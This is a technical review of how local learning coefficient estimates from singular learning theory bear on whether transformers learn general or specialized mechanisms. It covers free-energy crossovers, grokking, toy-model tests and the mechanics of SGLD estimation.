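# Local learning coefficient measurements in transformers as evidence about general and specialized mechanisms

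## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) measures how tightly the loss of a trained neural network constrains its parameters. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to individual trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Researchers now estimate it in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Among other things, they hope to learn from the geometry of the loss whether a trained transformer solves its tasks with one reusable mechanism or many narrow ones.

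A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these outputs, from tens of thousands in toy models to many billions in commercial ones. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which for a language model is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit of loss is the nat. A probability of one half for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step of training.

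Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and usually a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. The best-known heads are induction heads. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later repeats "the". A head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses these records to find the token that followed the first "the", and raises the probability that the next token is "cat".

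### General and specialized mechanisms

A general mechanism is a single computation that serves many tasks or inputs and still works on tasks absent from training. An induction head is a good example. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, whether or not the training data ever paired the two. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) contrasts such heads, which contribute to very different kinds of tasks, with components tied to a single concept or fact, such as neurons that detect French. A specialized mechanism is a computation that serves a narrow set of tasks or inputs and fails outside it, and memorization is the extreme case. Many specialized mechanisms can together perform a task reasonably well. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics,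 including neurons that favor answers with a certain digit pattern or in a certain numerical range.

Both definitions refer to behavior on unseen tasks, but an unseen task can still fall within the range that training covered, so a test for generality has to use tasks from outside that range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on regression problems in which a hidden vector of ten numbers (the task) generates example pairs, and the model must infer the rule from the examples. The training tasks came from a cap on a sphere. When the cap's half-angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly on tasks outside it. With wider caps, they did well on the whole sphere, including the part left out of training.

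Success outside that range still does not prove that one computation is responsible, since a large enough collection of narrow ones might cover the test tasks too. A general mechanism should therefore also use the same components across tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits (sets of components that carry out a task) extracted under different input conditions. Circuits with different components were interchangeable, with transfer efficiencies of 0.81 to 0.99 from one condition to another. In small transformers that had learned two separate rules, one retrieving the answer and one using a memorized mapping, the circuit for one rule did not work for the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). A difference in structure is therefore not enough evidence of two mechanisms without a failure to transfer.

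Training scores may not distinguish between models that have learned different rules. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) study transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses as well formed or not. The training data leave out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a model can classify every training example correctly by either checking the nesting or counting parentheses. The two rules give different answers only on the omitted strings, and independently trained models differed in which rule they learned.

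This matters for AI safety because a general-purpose optimizer, a single search procedure that a model could apply to any goal, would be a general mechanism in the sense above. If training favors general mechanisms, that would be one reason to expect such optimizers. A model made of narrow habits would tend to lose its competence in unfamiliar situations, but an optimizer might remain competent and might pursue a goal its developers never intended.

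### The volume law

Take a network whose parameters w* sit at a local minimum of the loss, so that no small change to them lowers it. (The loss here is the average over the whole data distribution, not over one sample.) Fix a small tolerance ε and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Call the volume of this set V(ε). Watanabe proved, under some technical conditions, that as ε goes to zero

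V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer, the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and a plain power law remains. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in bits: λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify a good enough parameter setting after one halves an already small tolerance.

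Degeneracy is freedom to change parameters without raising the loss. When there is more degeneracy around a solution, the volume shrinks more slowly and λ is lower. A solution with a higher λ is more complex. Watanabe's free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner choosing between solutions of equal loss favors the one with the lower λ.

Small examples illustrate the exponent. In each, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when every parameter is zero, and every parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

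| Loss near the minimum | V at ε = 0.01 | V at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| does not depend on x | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (u + v)² | 0.39 | 0.04 | about 10 | 1/2 |

If the loss is x², it stays below ε when x is within √ε of zero, an interval of length 2√ε. Cutting ε a hundredfold shrinks this interval tenfold, so the exponent is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and the same cut shrinks it only about 3.2-fold, so the exponent is 1/4. The loss still depends on x, but it is so flat near zero that it stays below ε over a longer interval. If the loss doesn't depend on x at all, it stays below ε over the whole range of x, however small ε is, and the exponent is 0.

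The last row comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). An opposite change in v cancels a change in u, leaving the output the same. The good settings therefore fill a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length stays nearly fixed. There are two parameters but only one constraint, so λ = 1/2.

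This example shows that the coefficients of a network's parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. With v fixed, u has a coefficient of 1/2, and with u fixed, so does v. These sum to 1, but the joint coefficient is 1/2. The sum can also be smaller than the joint coefficient, as it is when two components back each other up in the following way. Suppose the output is a + b − ab and training has settled on a = b = 1. While either parameter stays at 1, changing the other doesn't affect the output, so each looks unused by itself and has a coefficient of 0. But changing both does affect the output. If u and v now stand for the displacements of a and b from 1, the squared error is u²v², which Ji and colleagues show to have a joint coefficient of 1/2, with multiplicity 2.

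### Constrained directions, not curvature

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the exponents add. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example x² + y⁴ + z⁴, for which λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If the data constrain all d parameters of a model, so that the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the settings within tolerance ε fill an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, which is 500,000 for a model with a million parameters.

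Neural networks fall below this ceiling because many of their parameter settings compute the same function. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats 2λ as an effective dimension. In favorable cases, one can work out the change in λ by counting parameters. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) follows a tiny network as its features shift from a pentagon to a hexagon. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon left free, and λ rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

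The LLC does not depend on how steep the loss is. For example, the loss ax² + by² + cz² has λ = 3/2 for all positive a, b and c, because steepness affects only the constant in front of the power law. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

The usual tools for describing a loss landscape measure steepness using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace adds up the curvature over all directions, so x² and 100x² have traces of 2 and 200, although the LLC, λ, is 1/2 for both. The Hessian's rank is closer to what the LLC measures because it counts the curved directions. But rank can't distinguish x⁴, whose second derivative is zero at its minimum, from a parameter that doesn't affect the loss. The functions x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ both have an all-zero Hessian at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

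Curvature also depends on the coordinates used to describe the model. Substituting x = 10z into the loss x² gives 100z², which is a hundred times as sharp, although the model is the same. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and smoothly invertible change of variables. Such a change stretches small volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants, which can alter c but not the exponent λ. The proof relies on the limit as ε goes to zero, because V(ε) does change with the coordinates at any fixed tolerance.

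The Fisher information is a matrix closely related to the Hessian. It measures how steeply the model's predictions change, to second order, in each parameter direction. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the rank of the matrix of first derivatives of the model's log-odds, if this rank stays constant around the trained parameters. The Fisher matrix at the trained parameters has the same rank. The loss (y + x²)² meets the constant-rank condition and has λ = 1/2. Fixing y at zero, as one does when measuring a single component, leaves the loss x⁴, which violates the condition. The rank at the minimum is then 0, but λ is 1/4.

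### Limits of the definition

λ does not rank algorithms by their inherent simplicity, so a general rule can have a higher coefficient than a memorized table. Lau and colleagues give a counterexample, a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 and output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from the table, the best setting is w = 0. Near it, the output error is proportional to w⁸, so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the data come from the identity function, the best setting is w = 1, the squared error grows quadratically with the distance from it, and λ = 1/2. Lau and colleagues admit that the example feels contrived, because the parameters of a real network are more like source code than like a setting that mixes two finished programs. They think the coefficient may depend less on the architecture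 among neural networks than the example suggests, but until someone establishes this, nobody can assume that the general mechanism has the lower λ.

The coefficient also depends on the data, because the loss is an average over them. A parameter that affects only the handling of French contributes nothing to λ if the data contain no French. Wang and Murfet took trained bracket classifiers and recomputed their coefficients on data enriched with strings that are almost properly nested. The estimates rose substantially for models that check the nesting and hardly at all for models that count. Ji and colleagues prove that changing the relative frequency of inputs by bounded factors does not change the exact coefficient, provided that one measures the loss against the trained model's own predictions, but estimates made at finite precision can still change. Almost-nested strings were rare but present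 in the original bracket data, so the rise that Wang and Murfet measured may reflect a change in the estimate rather than in the exact coefficient.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists being at a local minimum among the preconditions for using the LLC. Away from a minimum, some nearby settings have a lower loss than the current one, so the set of settings within tolerance no longer shrinks to nothing as ε does, and the exponent is no longer meaningful. Most checkpoints are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless apply the standard estimator throughout training. It samples nearby parameters with noisy gradient steps (SGLD), and they report stable values if they hold the samples close enough to the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues use the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, though of a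 different loss from the one that training lowered.

Work on transformers relies on such estimates, and few exact values exist to check them against. Researchers have derived exact values for linear networks and a handful of other models, to which Cullen and colleagues have added two-layer networks with a quadratic activation. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for three-layer networks with more general activations.

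Even an exact coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters, not which algorithm the model runs. Landscapes with different shapes can have the same coefficient. For example, x²y⁴ and (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴ both have λ = 1/4 at the origin. The coefficient also doesn't measure how important a constraint is. Ji and colleagues consider a model whose average output is s times a single parameter. Its coefficient is 1/2 for every positive s, but setting the parameter to zero can have an arbitrarily large or small effect, depending on s. Comparing a general mechanism with a specialized one therefore requires identifying them first, using tasks from outside the training range and interventions on the components, and then comparing their coefficients in the same architecture and on the same data.

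## What a crossover between specialized and general solutions would look like

Suppose a transformer can solve its training tasks with either one general mechanism or a collection of specialized ones, and someone has measured the loss and LLC of both solutions. Singular learning theory then predicts which solution a Bayesian learner would favor and how much data it would take to reverse that preference. The prediction applies only partly to transformers, because they learn by gradient descent.

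### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings. After n training samples, it multiplies each setting's prior weight by exp(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on the samples. The weight of a region of parameter space is the sum of the weights in it. The region's free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this sum, so the learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy.

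One can guess the form of F from the volume law. Take a region around a solution with loss ℓ. A setting whose loss exceeds ℓ by much more than 1/n loses almost all its weight to the exponential, and a setting within about 1/n of ℓ keeps most of it. The weight of the region is therefore roughly exp(−nℓ) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula that Watanabe proved by more careful means:

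F = nℓ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

The loss term grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the λ term grows only with its logarithm. A solution with higher loss but lower λ can therefore have the lower free energy when data are scarce, but with enough data the solution with lower loss does.

To compare two solutions, one subtracts their free energies, as Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, do. Let the simple solution have the lower λ and the accurate solution the lower loss, and write Δλ and Δℓ for the two gaps, both taken as positive. Then

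log-odds of simple over accurate = Δλ log n − n Δℓ + lower-order terms

If the lower-order terms cancel, the preference flips where

n / log n = Δλ / Δℓ

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. With Δλ = 50 and Δℓ = 0.001 nats, the ratio Δλ/Δℓ is 50,000 and the critical sample size is about 670,000. At 100,000 samples the log-odds are 476 in favor of the simple solution, and at a million they are 309 in favor of the accurate one. Near the critical size the log-odds change by about one for every 1,100 samples, so the odds flip abruptly, from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it within some 10,000 samples.

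If the loss gap is ten times smaller, the critical sample size rises to about 7.9 million. Predicting how much data a crossover takes therefore requires knowing the loss gap as accurately as the gap in λ, and the loss gap between two good solutions may be tiny.

### Four cases

Either solution can have the lower loss, and either can have the lower λ. This leaves four cases, and they predict different things.

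| Case | Loss of the general solution | λ of the general solution | Prediction of the leading terms as n grows | λ at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lower | higher | specialized first, then general | rises |
| B | higher | lower | general first, then specialized | rises |
| C | equal or lower | lower | general at every n; if it arrives late, something else delayed it | falls, if the model switches to the general solution |
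| D | higher | higher | specialized at every n | falls, if the model drops a general solution it had formed |

The loss in the table is measured on the training distribution, so the formula does not account for how well a general mechanism works on unseen tasks. This makes case B natural whenever the training tasks form a fixed list. Carroll and colleagues study regression problems built from a list of M tasks. For every finite M, a predictor that uses the list can reach a lower training loss than ridge regression, the general rule that does not depend on the list.

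Case A requires that the specialized collection does not cover some inputs. For example, a memorized table of common word pairs does not help predict an invented name that recurs through a story, but an induction head does. A model that forms the head could reach a lower loss, but with a higher λ.

λ rises at the switch in both A and B, although the general mechanism arrives in A and disappears in B. A jump in λ is therefore no sign by itself that a general mechanism has formed. To tell the two apart, one has to test the model before and after the jump on tasks from outside the training range. Its loss on them should fall in case A and rise in case B.

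Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later, appears to belong to case C. In the networks that Cullen and colleagues analyze, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss, and the generalizing one has the lower λ. The leading terms favor the generalizing solution from the start, so they cannot explain why the network reaches it late. Cullen and colleagues attribute the delay to optimization dynamics.

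Carroll and colleagues point out that lower-order terms could also produce such a switch in a Bayesian learner. Suppose the two solutions have equal loss, but the general solution's λ is lower by 50 and its bounded terms are higher by 500, perhaps because the prior gives its region little weight. The posterior then favors memorization until 50 log n reaches 500, at about 22,000 samples. This is still a crossover in the amount of data, whereas a network groks on a fixed dataset.

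In case D, neither leading term favors the general solution. If a model forms a general solution anyway and keeps it, either something other than loss and λ must be selecting it, or the measurement of loss or λ must be wrong.

### The crossover in number of tasks

We have treated Δλ as fixed so far, but it should depend on the task diversity M, the number of distinct tasks in the training distribution. For a collection of specialized mechanisms, λ should grow with M because each new task requires another mechanism, whereas for a general mechanism that already handles the new task, λ should stay roughly the same.

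In an invented example, the general solution has λ = 40 for any number of tasks, while the specialized solution's λ is 5 per task. The two are equal at eight tasks. With three tasks, the specialized solution has a much lower λ of 15, but with twenty its λ is 100, much higher than the general solution's.

The general solution is more complex than the specialized one when the number of tasks, M, is below eight, and more degenerate when M is above eight. It can't be both at the same M, because a higher λ means more complexity and less degeneracy. Claims that general mechanisms are complex and claims that they are degenerate can both be right about the same mechanism, but only at different values of M, so either claim should specify M.

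The crossover in λ is at eight tasks, but a Bayesian learner's preference also depends on the losses and on n. If the losses are equal, the preference flips at eight tasks regardless of the amount of data. If the specialized solution's loss is lower by 0.001 nats, the result depends on both the number of tasks and n. With five tasks, the specialized solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ, which is case D. With twenty tasks, the comparison is in case B, with Δλ = 60, and the learner prefers the general solution until about 820,000 samples. With a hundred tasks, Δλ is 460 and the learner prefers the general solution until about 7.3 million samples. If the general solution has the lower loss, the comparison moves from case A to case C as the number of tasks passes eight.

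In practice the loss gap changes with M as well. A long list of tasks drawn at random looks more and more like the distribution behind it, so knowing the list helps less and less. Carroll and colleagues combine the two trends into a prediction for their regression transformers:

- With few tasks, training should go straight to the specialized solution.
- With an intermediate number, it should approach the general solution first and then leave it, and it should leave later as M grows.
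- With many tasks, the switch should come so late that training ends before it.

The transformers broadly behaved this way. The estimated λ of the specialized solution rose above that of the general one at about the number of tasks where the transformers began to pass through the general solution on the way to the specialized one.

### Whether the costs add up

Adding 5 to λ for each task assumes that the λ of a collection is the sum of its members' λ values. Dmitry Vaintrob's series of posts on memorization and generalization starts from a similar assumption. His first example is a program that conjugates French verbs. If the program is short of memory, it should keep the routine for regular verbs and drop the routines for irregular ones, because the regular routine covers more cases for its length. In this picture, a circuit's efficiency is its benefit divided by its size, so a general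 rule and an exception differ only in degree.

The later post *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* turns this into a model of a neural network. Each circuit adds to the log-odds of the right answer and has a size, defined roughly as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program implements it. Both quantities sum over circuits. A network with a limited budget then keeps only the circuits above some cutoff in efficiency.

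The free energy formula gives such a cutoff. A circuit that lowers the average loss by δ and raises λ by κ lowers the free energy once n / log n exceeds κ/δ. Suppose there are a hundred equally common tasks, and any circuit lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on the tasks it serves. With the same invented values of κ as before, the general circuit (κ = 40) serves every task and lowers the free energy from about 3,200 samples. A specialized circuit (κ = 5) serves only one task, so it lowers the average loss by 0.001 and needs about 54,000 samples. The general circuit therefore appears first, although it raises λ eight times as much. With only four tasks, a specialized circuit needs about 1,500 samples and appears before the general one.

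This scale also has a floor. In a dataset of D examples, a network can memorize one more example, which improves its accuracy by 1/D for a constant increase in complexity. Vaintrob concludes that any circuit with an efficiency below about 1/D is less efficient than memorization. A rule that covers only a handful of the training examples may therefore not be worth learning.

The first of two objections to these sums is that benefits add only if the circuits carry independent information about the answer, as Vaintrob says. A general mechanism and a specialized one for the same task don't carry independent information. Once the general circuit in the example has removed the 0.1 nats of loss, the specialized circuits have no loss left to remove, so they would enter only if they did their own tasks better than the general circuit does.

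*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, the write-up of a hackathon project, directly checks whether each circuit in a network adds to its LLC. It studies networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p, as one adds hours on a clock with p hours. A network that generalizes usually forms several circuits, each doing the whole sum in its own way. For p = 53, different training runs produced between four and seven circuits. The LLC estimates for these networks were all within about 10% of each other, whereas a network with seven circuits would have an LLC 75% higher than one with four if every circuit added the same amount.

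The proposed explanation is that the circuits back each other up. While one works, the parameters of the others can change with little harm, so redundant circuits add few constraints. According to the write-up, this should hold only for a middle range of regularization (a penalty on large weights). Under strong regularization, a simple statistical model predicts that the constraints multiply with the number of circuits.

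The sum of the mechanisms' coefficients was a much better predictor when the mechanisms served different inputs and so couldn't replace each other. The same project trained networks on random operation tables, which can only be memorized. For p up to 25, the estimated coefficient was about equal to the number of training examples (0.8p²), apart from a constant offset. Each memorized example therefore added about one to the estimate. The fit was worse above 25, which the write-up attributes to the networks being too small to memorize that many examples.

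For the networks that generalize, the estimated local learning coefficient was about 8p. The fits for generalizing and memorizing networks meet near p = 10 if one extends them downward and ignores the offset. This crossover is an extrapolation, because the smallest prime in the experiment was 23. The coefficient of a general solution need not be constant, since here it grows with p, though more slowly than the coefficient of a memorizing solution.

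A specialized solution may have a lower local learning coefficient than the sum of its parts' coefficients if the parts share mechanisms. For example, tasks that use the same token representations add the complexity of those representations only once. In Carroll and colleagues' transformers, the estimate for the specialized solution stopped rising above 32 tasks, although they suspect that these models had learned it incompletely. Fitting a straight line to estimates at two or three values of M is therefore an unreliable way to locate a crossover.

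The free energy formula is also hard to apply to memorization because it keeps each solution fixed while n grows. A network that memorizes every example changes as examples are added, and its λ rises with each one, so one can't put a single value of λ for memorization into the equation for the critical sample size.

### A test in a network with known coefficients

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues test the predicted critical sample size on the toy network whose features move from a pentagon to a hexagon, for which the exact coefficients are known. The network has 18 parameters. It receives six features, only one of which is active at a time, compresses them into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each feature it represents corresponds to an arrow in the plane. The pentagon represents five of the features,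 and the hexagon represents all six.

The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.0482 against 0.0687), but its λ is higher by 1.5. The λ gap divided by the loss gap is 73, and the leading terms alone give a critical sample size of about 445. Chen and colleagues also include a constant term from the prior. Their prior makes large weights less probable, and the hexagon needs larger weights, which adds about 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. Including this term raises the predicted critical sample size to 601.

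They then sampled from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. They used ten datasets at each sample size and sorted the sampled networks mainly by counting the polygon's corners. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 samples, as predicted.

This is good evidence for the formula and for including its lower-order terms, since the prediction would have been at least a quarter too low without the prior's contribution. (For a transition from a square to the pentagon, the same kind of term moves the prediction from 327 to 380.) Constants of this size would hardly matter at larger scales. In the earlier example with a critical sample size of 670,000, a constant of 10 shifts the crossover by under 2%. But the prior's contribution grows with the squared size of the weights, so it could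 differ by far more than 10 between two solutions in a transformer with millions of parameters. A difference of 500 would move that crossover to 1.2 million.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 samples. They started one set of runs near a square and another at parameter settings sampled from the posterior for 100 samples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known solutions and fell suddenly between them, and the estimated λ rose at each fall. At 1,000 samples the posterior already puts more probability on the hexagon than on the pentagon, but no reported SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two may be far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, or that the transition is possible but rare.

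From this they propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. They don't claim the converse, which the results so far for the pentagon and hexagon would contradict. Their free energy calculations support the hypothesis for six of the eight transitions they saw in training. For the other two, the predicted critical sample sizes are so small that slight changes in λ or in the constants determine whether a Bayesian transition exists.

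One consequence of the hypothesis can be checked without knowing n. Because n / log n increases with n, each transition in a Bayesian sequence must have a higher ratio Δλ/Δℓ than the one before it, if the constants cancel. Each successive increase in λ must then reduce the loss by less per unit of λ. A plot of loss against λ for the successive plateaus should therefore fall steeply at first and then flatten, as it does for the toy network. A curve that became steeper would count against a Bayesian reading of the sequence.

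The hexagon represents more of the input than the pentagon, but it isn't general in the sense of working on tasks absent from training. The experiment tests the formula. It doesn't show which of the four cases applies to general and specialized mechanisms in a transformer.

### From Bayesian selection to gradient training

Cullen and colleagues give the usual reason for applying a theory of Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent, which is that SGD with a constant step size behaves in many cases like a noisy random walk whose long-run distribution approximates a posterior. Such a walk spends more time in regions with lower free energy. But they warn against treating training time as sample size. In a grokking experiment the dataset stays the same, so the sample size n never passes a critical value, and only the network's position in a fixed landscape changes.

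If each training step uses new data, the number of samples seen grows with training, and the analogy is closer. Even then, a Bayesian learner compares all solutions at every sample size n, while a network in training has only one parameter setting at a time and must move through parameter space to reach another.

Gradient-based training can't reach some solutions in any reasonable time. In parity learning, the model must predict whether an odd number of certain hidden bits are switched on. Vaintrob uses this problem as the extreme example, because a short general algorithm exists and is best under any measure that combines size and accuracy, but gradient methods cannot find it in a number of steps polynomial in the problem size. A general mechanism can therefore have the lower loss and the lower λ and still never appear.

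Networks may also learn circuits in a different order than the efficiency cutoff suggests. The cutoff describes how a trained network's circuits fail as noise is added to its parameters, starting with the least efficient. According to *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, training is not this process in reverse, because it is biased more toward small circuits than efficient ones. Memorizing a single example takes a very small circuit, which would help explain why memorization often comes first. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this model of training is incomplete, since a large network that followed it exactly would memorize everything and never grok.

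Carroll and colleagues report a more specific mismatch. For any finite number of tasks M, the specialized solution to their regression problem has the lower loss, so a Bayesian learner must eventually adopt it. But when M was large enough, their transformers kept the general solution throughout training. The paper lists several possible reasons, including too little training, too little capacity, an inability to keep learning late in training, and a real difference between Bayesian and gradient-based selection. Its analysis doesn't distinguish between these. In the same year, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) still listed as a research question how well the free energy can predict when a model will grok.

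The best evidence that something like the Bayesian tradeoff holds in gradient training comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on mixtures of tasks of three kinds (inferring the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification) and varied the number of tasks and training steps. For each kind, they derived two ideal predictors, a specialized one based on the list of training tasks and a general one based on the full distribution from which those tasks were drawn. They then computed posterior odds between the two from each predictor's loss and a penalty for its complexity, and used these odds to weight an average of the two predictors.

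This average has three free parameters and doesn't use the transformers' weights, but it closely matched their outputs throughout training, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit the parameters. It reproduced the change from specialized to general behavior as the number of tasks rises, and the return to specialized behavior when training continues at intermediate numbers of tasks. The time before the specialized solution replaced the general one grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. From the free energy formula, we would expect the critical sample size in case B to grow in the same way, because Δλ grows with M while Δℓ shrinks.

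However, the penalty in these odds is not the LLC, so the result supports a tradeoff between loss and some form of simplicity without showing whether λ is the right measure of that simplicity. A stricter test would replace the penalty with the measured LLCs of the two solutions and check whether the odds still predict when the transformers switch.

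## How the coefficient is estimated and how an estimate goes wrong

Nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues' estimator instead measures the average rise in loss when the parameters move randomly around their trained values. The result depends on half a dozen settings, and some choices produce stable estimates that are far from the exact coefficient.

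### From a volume to an average

The procedure starts from a checkpoint w* and a dataset of n samples. Write L_n(w) for the average loss of parameter setting w on these samples. The next step is to define a probability distribution over settings near w*, called the localized tempered posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

The first term makes settings with a higher loss less probable, and the inverse temperature nβ says how much less. The second term makes distant settings less probable, and its strength is γ. Without it, the distribution would spread over every good solution in parameter space. The estimate is the average rise in loss under this distribution, multiplied by nβ:

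λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

The estimate works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by about e is proportional to e^(λ−1). Weighting that volume by exp(−nβe) gives e a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. For example, with λ = 50 and nβ = 1,000, the loss rises by 0.05 nats on average. The argument assumes that the samples stay at losses low enough for the volume law to hold, and that the pull toward w* does not limit how far they spread. Both assumptions become more accurate as nβ grows.

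Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. Watanabe proved that at this value the average of nL_n has the same leading terms as the free energy. For a million samples, this makes nβ about 72,000. Studies of transformers usually use much lower values of nβ because the sampler behaves better. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, point out that Watanabe's theory also allows β to be another constant divided by log n. But in practice nβ is often a fixed number such as 10 or 30, and the original rule would give 30 for a dataset of only about 150 samples.

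### The sampler and its settings

To draw settings from this distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ (w − w*) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η

where η is the step size and ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m samples. Each step moves the parameters toward lower loss and back toward w*, then adds independent noise to every parameter. Because the chain starts at w*, where the rise in loss is zero, the early steps would make the average too low, so one discards them as burn-in. Averaging the batch losses of the remaining steps takes no extra computation, since SGLD already needs them for the gradients.

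| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The chain spreads too slowly and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge |
| Inverse temperature nβ | Weak constraints hardly count | The chain needs smaller steps to stay stable |
| Localization strength γ | The chain can leave for another solution | The pull toward w* overwhelms the loss |
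| Batch size m | Gradients and losses are noisier | Each step takes more computation |
| Burn-in | Early steps near w* lower the average | Few steps remain to average |
| Chain length | The estimate is too low | Only computation is wasted |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size, η, the most important of these. They check it using the acceptance probability of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that corrects numerical errors by rejecting some of its steps. SGLD never rejects a step, but one can still compute this probability, say at every twentieth step, and tune η until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. Their text recommends increasing the step size when the probability is below this range, but this must be a mistake, since larger steps make numerical errors worse.

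*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim in choosing γ as a sampled region large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but too small to include neighboring minima. γ also affects how long the chain must run. In a direction where the loss has curvature μ, the spread of the samples settles in roughly 1/(η(nβμ + γ)) steps. For a small language model, Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 and a step size of η = 0.001, so the spread settles within about ten steps in any direction with nonnegative curvature. When γ and η are both small, the flattest directions can need millions of steps.

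The steepest direction limits the step size, while the shallowest ones that still matter determine the chain length. A landscape with very different curvatures therefore needs many small steps. Preconditioned SGLD reduces the problem by giving each parameter its own step size, through a matrix A that multiplies the drift. The variance of the noise must be multiplied by A as well, or the chain samples from a different distribution. (The equation that Lau and colleagues print leaves the noise unscaled.)

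One test of preconditioning used small feedforward networks. It divided one layer's weights by a factor and multiplied the next layer's by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged. The estimated coefficient stayed constant, up to statistical error, as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, the preconditioning matrix was set by hand from the known factor, whereas in a real network the sampler has to estimate the matrix as it runs.

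### The quadratic case

If the loss is quadratic around w*, one can work out what a perfect sampler would return. Let μᵢ be the curvature in direction i, so that moving a distance x in this direction raises the loss by ½μᵢx². The localized posterior is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβμᵢ + γ) in direction i. Writing τ for nβ and r² for 1/γ, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Each curved direction adds 1/2 to the exact coefficient λ, but it adds less to the estimate at any finite temperature. It adds only 1/4 when its curvature equals γ/(nβ). If three directions have curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, the exact λ is 1 because two of them are curved.

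| τr² = nβ/γ | From μ = 1 | From μ = 0.01 | From μ = 0 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.745 |
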